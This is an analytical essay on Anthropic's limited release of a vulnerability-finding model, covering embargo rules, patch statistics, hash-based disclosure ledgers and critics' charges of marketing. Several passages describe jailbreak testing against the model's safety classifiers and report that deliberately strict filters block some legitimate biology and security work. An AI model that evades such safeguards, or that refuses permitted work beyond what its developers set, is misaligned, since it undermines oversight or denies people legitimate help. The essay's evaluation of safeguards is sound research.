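Defenders who were not partners had much more to gain from the announcement. They included nearly every hospital, bank and local government, and most of them would get no other notice. A hospital's IT manager could start installing updates within days instead of months, or disconnect an old server that nobody could update, without access to the model. But he may have needed the announcement to persuade the hospital's directors to pay for the work. Without it, these organisations would have found out when the first attacks arrived, while the partners were already protected.

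Anthropic also explained in the announcement why it had limited the release. It expected such models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, but warned that attackers could have the advantage at first if developers released the models carelessly.

On balance the announcement was justified. The case for describing the method is weaker, because a hospital can act on the warning without knowing how the search worked. The description probably did little harm here, since others already used similar methods.

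Early notice can do more harm than good when outsiders have no defence to prepare. In the DNA screening case, an early announcement would have revealed the gap to criminals when only a few companies could close it.

A developer also has to convince people that the danger is real without publishing the evidence. Anthropic partly solved this with cryptographic hashes, which Vidoc Security mentions in its account. A hash is a short code calculated from a document. If the hash is well made, nobody can practically work out the document from it or write a different document that produces the same hash. Anthropic could publish the hash of a report in April and the report itself after the patch, letting anyone check that the report existed in April. The hash doesn't prove that the flaw was serious, so outsiders still have to wait for the patch to judge that.

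### Learning from limited use

The developer can also learn about attackers during a period of limited use. While a model runs only on the developer's servers, staff can see what people try to do with it, close accounts and strengthen the filters, as Anthropic did for Fable 5 in June.

However, the behavior of vetted partners is a poor guide to how people will misuse the model after its general release. The developer picks partners who are unlikely to misuse it. They know that the developer records their activity, and they would lose valuable access if they were caught. A criminal who passed the checks would have good reason to behave until the general release, when he could hide among millions of customers.

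Even a perfect record among partners would be weak evidence that a wider release would be safe. Suppose 200 organisations use a model for three months and none misuses it. If each had a 1.5% chance of misusing it, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no misuse. The same rate among a million customers would mean 15,000 people misusing the model. The customers' real rate could easily be higher than 1.5%, because they would include the kind of people the developer had rejected as partners.

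The group that got into Mythos Preview in April was an accidental sample of unvetted users. They reportedly didn't use it for hacking, but they were enthusiasts who collected information about unreleased models and were willing to talk to a reporter, so they aren't representative of criminals.

Partners can tell a developer much more about honest use than about misuse. They can show how often a filter blocks legitimate security work, whether the model damages systems by mistake, and how many of its reports are false alarms. To learn about misuse, the developer needs other sources. It can pay skilled testers to attack the safeguards, as Anthropic did before releasing Fable 5. Before the general release, it can also turn off the most dangerous functions and open the model to a small random selection of ordinary customers. This group would include a few people with bad intentions, and the developer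 could see what they tried before many more gained access.

### Signs that an embargo should be shorter

A developer may learn that an embargo no longer protects people, but the right response depends on what the developer is keeping secret. Users of a flawed system need to know about the flaw once attackers do. But releasing a model to everyone because an attacker has gained access to it would only give more attackers access.

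| Sign | Response for a secret flaw | Response for a withheld model |
|---|---|---|
| Someone uses the flaw in an attack | Warn users within days, with a temporary precaution if there is no patch | Check whether the attacker had access to the model |
| A second person reports the flaw independently | Assume that attackers know it, and cut the remaining time to days | None for one report; many suggest that public models are catching up |
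| A public model finds the flaw without hints | The same | Test the model on other flaws from the same search |
| The fix or an accurate description appears in public | Release the patch and a clear notice at once | None |
| An unknown person uses the model | Find out which flaws the account uncovered, and fix those first | Close the account, warn partners and look for others |
| A model with similar abilities appears with open weights | Shorten every embargo on flaws that it can find | Treat the head start as over |

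A second report of the same flaw is the most common of these signs and the easiest to dismiss as a nuisance, so whoever handles the reports should record duplicates instead of just deleting them. If five of a company's 50 embargoed flaws are reported again in the first month, the other 45 are probably less secret than the company had hoped.

Rumours are harder to judge. Attackers learn almost nothing from a vague claim on social media that a browser has a serious flaw, and if every such claim ended an embargo, anyone could end one by making something up. But if a rumour names the right component, attackers learn where to search. The finder and the vendor should agree at the start which signs will end the embargo and who decides whether one has occurred. Otherwise, a vendor that is running late can keep insisting that the evidence isn't strong enough.

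## Ending the delay and checking whether it worked

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it set no date for a general release. In June, the company recalled that it had hoped to eventually offer models of that strength to all its users, once it had developed safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse. It could instead have tied the release to a date, a certain share of flaws being patched, or a rival's release. Each of these conditions would have given the company and its partners different reasons to hurry.

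### Four rules for ending a delay

| Rule | What it rewards | How someone could game it | How it can stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Finishing repairs on time | Rushing out a partial patch | The developer postpones because an important partner is late |
| A share of flaws patched | Repairing known flaws | Searching less, or leaving difficult flaws off the list | New flaws arrive faster than engineers fix old ones |
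| Safeguards strong enough for general release | Work on filters and monitoring | Choosing easy tests | Nobody can make the safeguards perfect |
| A rival's release | Little except watching competitors | Picking a benchmark on which a rival looks equal | No rival releases a comparable model |

A fixed date works best for a single flaw that one vendor has to fix. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets the dates for flaws that its models find. Maintainers have 90 days for anything Anthropic reports before the end of 2026. From 1 January 2027, the company aims to publish serious flaws after 30 days and others after 45, with 14 more days for a maintainer who is making progress. It will generally wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. Shorter deadlines make sense when others often rediscover the same flaws, but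 they are hard on a volunteer who receives ten reports at once, so Anthropic says it will try to agree on a pace with a project before sending it a large batch.

A rule based on the share of flaws patched seems closest to the purpose of the delay, but the developer may never meet it if the model finds flaws faster than engineers can patch them. Suppose a developer promises to release its model once engineers have patched 90% of the serious flaws the model has found. If the model finds 300 new flaws a week and engineers patch 200, the share settles at about two-thirds and the release never comes. The developer could raise the share most quickly by no longer looking for flaws. It could avoid this by closing the list after a set period, such as the first eight weeks, and giving more weight to flaws in widely used products. Even then, one unpaid maintainer could delay the release for everybody.

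Waiting for a rival lets the least cautious developer choose the date. It is still useful as a backstop.

Much of that rule's appeal is that a developer can improve its safeguards without waiting for thousands of maintainers. But the safeguards cover only the developer's own model and don't fix any flaws in the world's software. The best arrangement is probably for the developer to require strong safeguards, check that the most dangerous flaws on a closed list have patches, and reconsider both conditions when a comparable open-weight model appears.

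### One model under two names

On 22 May, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for models like Mythos Preview. Eighteen days later, it called its safeguards "robust enough for a general release" and launched Fable 5. In the month before the launch, it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem, so the safeguards may have improved that quickly. However, Anthropic both set the standard and decided when it had met it. The decision would have been easier to trust if the company had published a pass mark in advance and let an outside tester apply it.

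Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. When someone uses Fable, separate AI systems called classifiers check the conversation for requests involving hacking, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training a competing model on Fable's answers). If a classifier detects such a request, a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user is told. In Anthropic's early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Vetted security users get Mythos, without the hacking classifiers.

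In a later post on the hacking classifiers, Anthropic sorted requests into four groups:

- *Prohibited use*, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power station, which the classifiers should always block.
- *High-risk dual use*, such as writing exploits or testing a company's defences by breaking in. Security professionals do this every day, but Fable blocks it because Anthropic can't tell who is asking.
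- *Low-risk dual use*, such as finding flaws that other public models can also find. Fable allows many of these requests and blocks a large fraction as a safety margin.
- *Benign use*, such as debugging, installing patches and reading logs, which Fable should allow.

The boundary between the second and third groups moves. Anthropic wants to stop Fable from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find, so Fable can reasonably do more when a competitor releases a better model. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks also depends on what other tools can find, and it uses the example of Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell before then would count as serious, but the same jailbreak today would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw.

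This is sensible because blocking something attackers can easily get elsewhere only inconveniences honest users. It also means that when a developer uses safeguards to delay access to a capability, ending the delay depends partly on what rivals release. Two developers could each justify relaxing their filters by pointing to the other's model.

Strict filters also let Anthropic release the model sooner. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), an Anthropic executive said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and that some legitimate work would go to the weaker model. Biologists lost most of Fable's help with their subject. Anthropic defended this by saying waiting for a more precise biology filter would have delayed general access by weeks or months.

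The safeguards against hacking also affected programmers, though less severely. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September, it published their scores side by side. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) noted that the safeguards lowered Fable 5.1's score on a programming benchmark whose tasks had nothing to do with hacking.

### How well the safeguards held

In Anthropic's own hacking evaluations, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress. Those evaluations covered only direct requests, with no attempts to evade the classifiers. Outside testers did try to evade them. One tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques on single harmful requests, but Fable never complied. The UK's AI Security Institute got further and made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short initial test.

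In an independent comparison in July, the safety research organisation FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack from each of four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300. This supports Anthropic's claim that its safeguards were unusually strong. It also shows that one developer's safeguards can do little to protect the public if attackers can switch to a model with weaker ones, although a model that is cheap to break isn't necessarily as good at hacking as Mythos.

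There is less evidence for the next version. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, describes this as the first time the AI Security Institute had no part in testing an Anthropic model before release. The institute had come closest to breaking the previous version. A developer that ends a delay because its safeguards are strong enough should want its most successful tester to test them again, since each new model can change what the safeguards have to stop.

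### What Glasswing found and fixed

By 22 May, Anthropic's roughly 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Anthropic did not say how many had been checked or fixed. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's delivery network, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

Mozilla's result is clearer because it includes the repairs. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with the older model Opus 4.6. Mozilla's staff may have contributed to the increase by working harder or having more practice, but an increase that large is hard to explain without a better model.

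Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and for these it published figures at each stage. The serious flaws looked like this on 22 May:

| Stage | Number | Share of a previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical | 6,202 | |
| Assessed by people, mostly at outside security firms | 1,752 | 28% of those rated high or critical |
| Real flaws | 1,587 | 90.6% of those assessed |
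| Real, and confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% of those assessed |
| Serious flaws reported to maintainers | 530 | |
| Patched | 75 | 14% of those reported |

The 14% is the most useful figure for judging the delay, because maintainers could hardly patch flaws that nobody had told them about. It still makes the project look slightly better than it should, since it leaves out another 827 confirmed flaws that Anthropic had yet to report. Supporters could also correctly quote the 90.6%, and critics the 1.2% that comes from dividing 75 by 6,202.

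Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most maintainers were still early in their 90 days, some had probably fixed flaws without announcing it, and many were overloaded. The first reason no longer applies, because the 90-day deadline for anything Anthropic had reported by 22 May passed by 20 August. The company published new figures on 2 November. These cover flaws of every severity, so they should be compared with the all-severity figures for May, which Coopersmith (2026) copied to the oss-security list at the time in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

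| Open-source flaws of all severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The share doubled but remained low. Many of the 5,087 reports were recent, so the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May are a fairer test. Even if all 629 patches were for those flaws, they would cover only 39% of them, leaving at least 61% with no known patch more than two months after their deadline. The true figure could be somewhat better, because Anthropic misses some quiet fixes and later found that some of its reports were duplicates. But the 90-day deadline did not get most of these flaws fixed.

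VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, takes a much harsher view. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), it counts only 217 fixes out of 37,966 findings, and just 15 new fixes since September. Poireault (2026) reported the lower number in the trade press, in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

In the German-language article *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) checked this against Anthropic (2026) and its dashboard. The 217 are entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, a separate list of individual findings, whereas the 629 include every reported flaw for which Anthropic knows of a released patch. That broader total had risen by 208 since early September, when Garrity (2026) recorded 421 in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Dividing by 37,966 is also unfair, because outside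 firms had reviewed only 17% of those findings. Still, Anthropic publishes two very different numbers for what most readers would take to be the same thing, and it could easily explain the gap on the page.

VulnCheck also misread the duplicates. The ledger's count of them rose from 2 to 1,670 in two months, which VulnCheck took as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. Better evidence of rediscovery comes from Garrity's September count of 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck noted an earlier case in which the security company AISLE had found a flaw in OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report arrived.

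### Why some maintainers asked for slower reports

Several maintainers told Anthropic in the spring that they had no capacity left, and some asked it to send reports more slowly so they had time to design patches. They were already receiving large numbers of poor AI-written reports from other people. A false report can take nearly as long to check as a real one, and maintainers can't tell them apart beforehand.

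Anthropic reported that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably includes only the flaws that maintainers had patched, so it leaves out the ones that were taking longest.

Checking reports has created a lot of work for the developers of the download tool curl. In May its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, spent hours narrowing five "confirmed" findings from Mythos down to the one minor flaw. Of 34 later reports from Anthropic that curl has published, its developers rejected 19 as not vulnerabilities, rated six as minor and had yet to assess nine, according to VulnCheck. The rejection rate is probably higher than for other projects, because other AI tools had already searched curl. Since 26 October curl has asked people to report minor and moderate flaws in public, because it has too many reports to handle privately.

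Severity ratings make it harder to choose what to fix first when nearly every flaw is rated urgent. Garrity found that, of the flaws both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% critical or high and the maintainers only 51.3%.

In October Anthropic began offering an opt-in scanner that sends maintainers reports with proposed fixes (Gooding, 2026, *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings*). Some projects choose to get reports that no outside expert has checked, which is quicker but means they must do the checking themselves. In a pilot with six projects, GitHub and Microsoft instead turned thousands of raw findings into 99 checked reports. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) presents this as the better model. It probably is for small projects, but a large project with paid security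 staff may prefer the raw list so that it can start on the worst flaws immediately.

Slowing down is also risky, because an attacker could find a flaw while it sits in Anthropic's queue. It is better to send the most dangerous flaws immediately, with a tested patch, and hold back the minor ones.

### What would show that the delay prevented harm

Finding a flaw does not protect anyone by itself. Suppose a model finds 1,000 suspected flaws during a delay, and maintainers patch 300 of them before the general release. If attackers would have found a tenth of those 300, only 30 of the patched flaws mattered. If half the affected machines have the patches by the time attacks begin, the delay has removed about half the danger from those 30 flaws, although the headline figure would still be 1,000. To know whether its delay had worked, a developer would need four kinds of evidence besides the number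 of flaws found.

**Flaws fixed before general release.** Mozilla's 271 fixes count here. For open-source software, the closest figure is the 97 patches known by 22 May, 18 days before Fable 5's release. Partners' repairs to their own products are mostly invisible, Cornelißen points out, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix flaws without saying who or what found them. These repairs may well be the project's largest benefit. Some of that spring's fixes would have happened without early access to Mythos. Customers of Anthropic's scanning service patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy.

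Anthropic warns that a released patch may not be widely installed, and its dashboard has no figures on installation. Some vendors could supply them fairly easily. A browser maker, for example, knows roughly how many users run each version. Researchers can also scan the internet for servers that still use an old version. Installation is much harder to measure for factory equipment, or for a small library that other companies have built into their products.

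VulnCheck has traced 442 entries (CVEs) in the public catalogue of known flaws to Anthropic. Attackers had exploited two of them by 9 November. One was in Ghost, a publishing platform, and let people without an account read a site's database. VulnCheck takes the low number to mean that the flaws were not much use to attackers, but it would also be low if the project had worked and users had installed the patches in time. To find out which explanation is right, someone would have to compare the 442 with similar flaws that people found in other ways, and check whether the attacks on Ghost began before or after its patch. Attacks can also go unnoticed for months, so the true number may be higher.

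Nobody has published a comparison between software in the Glasswing programme and software outside it. Simply comparing Glasswing partners with other companies would be misleading, because Anthropic chose large firms with good security teams, which would probably have suffered fewer attacks anyway. The partners' patches also protect many outsiders, which makes the programme's effect look smaller than it is.

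Anthropic could have produced a much better comparison from its own backlog. In May it had 827 confirmed serious flaws that it lacked the capacity to report at once. It could have reported the most dangerous immediately and the rest in random order, then compared attacks on the projects it told early with attacks on those it told late. It would be wrong to keep maintainers waiting just to run an experiment, but these maintainers had to wait anyway. Because so few attacks are known, the experiment might have needed thousands of flaws to show a difference in attacks, but it could have shown sooner whether early reports led to earlier patches.

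On present evidence, Glasswing fixed hundreds of flaws that outsiders can count, and probably many more. Fixing that many real flaws in important software almost certainly prevented some attacks, but nobody can yet say how many, or how much of the benefit came from withholding the model from everyone else.

### Publishing what was known, and when

In May Anthropic withheld the details of its partners' findings because publishing them would have put users at risk, and said it would provide much more once the patches were widely deployed. A full account after a delay should let a sceptical reader check both the danger and the response. It would include:

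- when the developer discovered the capability, whom it told and on what dates;
- the number of flaws at each stage, from suspected to installed patches, with the same definitions throughout;
- leaks and unauthorised use during the delay;
- the tests that the safeguards failed as well as those they passed;
- which dangerous flaws remain unfixed, at least as a total.

It is hard to prove afterwards what the developer knew at the start. A company could write an impressive report in November and claim that it had known everything in April. Anthropic deals with this by publishing cryptographic hashes. For each finding, it writes a document containing the project's name, a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and Claude's severity rating, then puts the document's hash in its ledger. On 2 November the ledger had 7,349 entries.

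The entry at first shows outsiders only the hash and a date, then adds the severity ratings once the maintainer has the report. When the disclosure window closes, Anthropic names the project and publishes the original document so that anyone can check it against the hash.

A hash proves only that a document existed by the day the hash became public, so it can't confirm an earlier date. The "date committed" in the ledger comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared. Anthropic discloses this, but Garrity complains that it updates the ledger rarely and in bulk, which makes the dates misleading. Anthropic could largely solve the problem by adding each hash on the day it writes the document, provided that somebody independent keeps copies of the ledger.

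Hashes also allow some selective reporting. A company could publish hashes of hundreds of findings and later reveal only the findings that turned out well. Anthropic's rule is never to remove a hash, so readers can at least count the withdrawn entries (419 in November), though they can't read most of them.

The same method would also work for capabilities that don't involve individual bugs. If in the summer Anthropic and OpenAI had published the hash of a sealed account of their encryption findings, outsiders could eventually have checked how long the government and the companies had known. A hash published now could prove only that they knew by December.

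### Were the restrictions marketing?

After the May update, the security writer Bruce Schneier argued that by declaring its product too dangerous to sell, a company also tells everyone how powerful it is. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he calls Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and says journalists uncritically repeated that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, a claim he considers untrue. He also finds the low number of patches odd and objects that Anthropic is asking the public to trust it without details.

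At first there was little public evidence. In April VulnCheck counted 40 CVEs credited to Anthropic's researchers, only one of them explicitly to Glasswing. The restrictions probably also increased demand, judging by the lobbying for access, and when Fable 5 went on sale, its audience had been hearing about Mythos since April.

Anthropic says that publishing details of unpatched flaws would help attackers. That is a good reason to withhold descriptions but not totals, which Anthropic has published since May. Other organisations have also supplied evidence that Anthropic does not control. Mozilla fixed its 271 flaws in public software, and the AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated attacks from beginning to end. Schneier's argument is stronger for finding flaws than for writing exploits, where Epoch AI found Mythos Preview clearly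 ahead.

The critics have interests too. VulnCheck advertises its data at the end of its posts, and claiming that Glasswing has failed attracts attention, just as claiming success does.

The delay also cost Anthropic money, since it could not sell the model to most of its customers for two months. That weakens the charge but doesn't refute it, because companies often give up sales for publicity. Anthropic may well have wanted both the safety and the attention. To a hospital or a bank, its motives matter less than whether the danger was real and the restrictions helped, and outsiders can investigate both without knowing those motives.

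Schneier's complaint about trust still applies to the 10,000 flaws that partners had found by May. Anthropic's ledger covers only open-source software, so the public cannot check that number or learn how many of the flaws the partners have fixed. Microsoft, Cisco and the other partners could publish their own hashes and patch totals without revealing anything an attacker could use.
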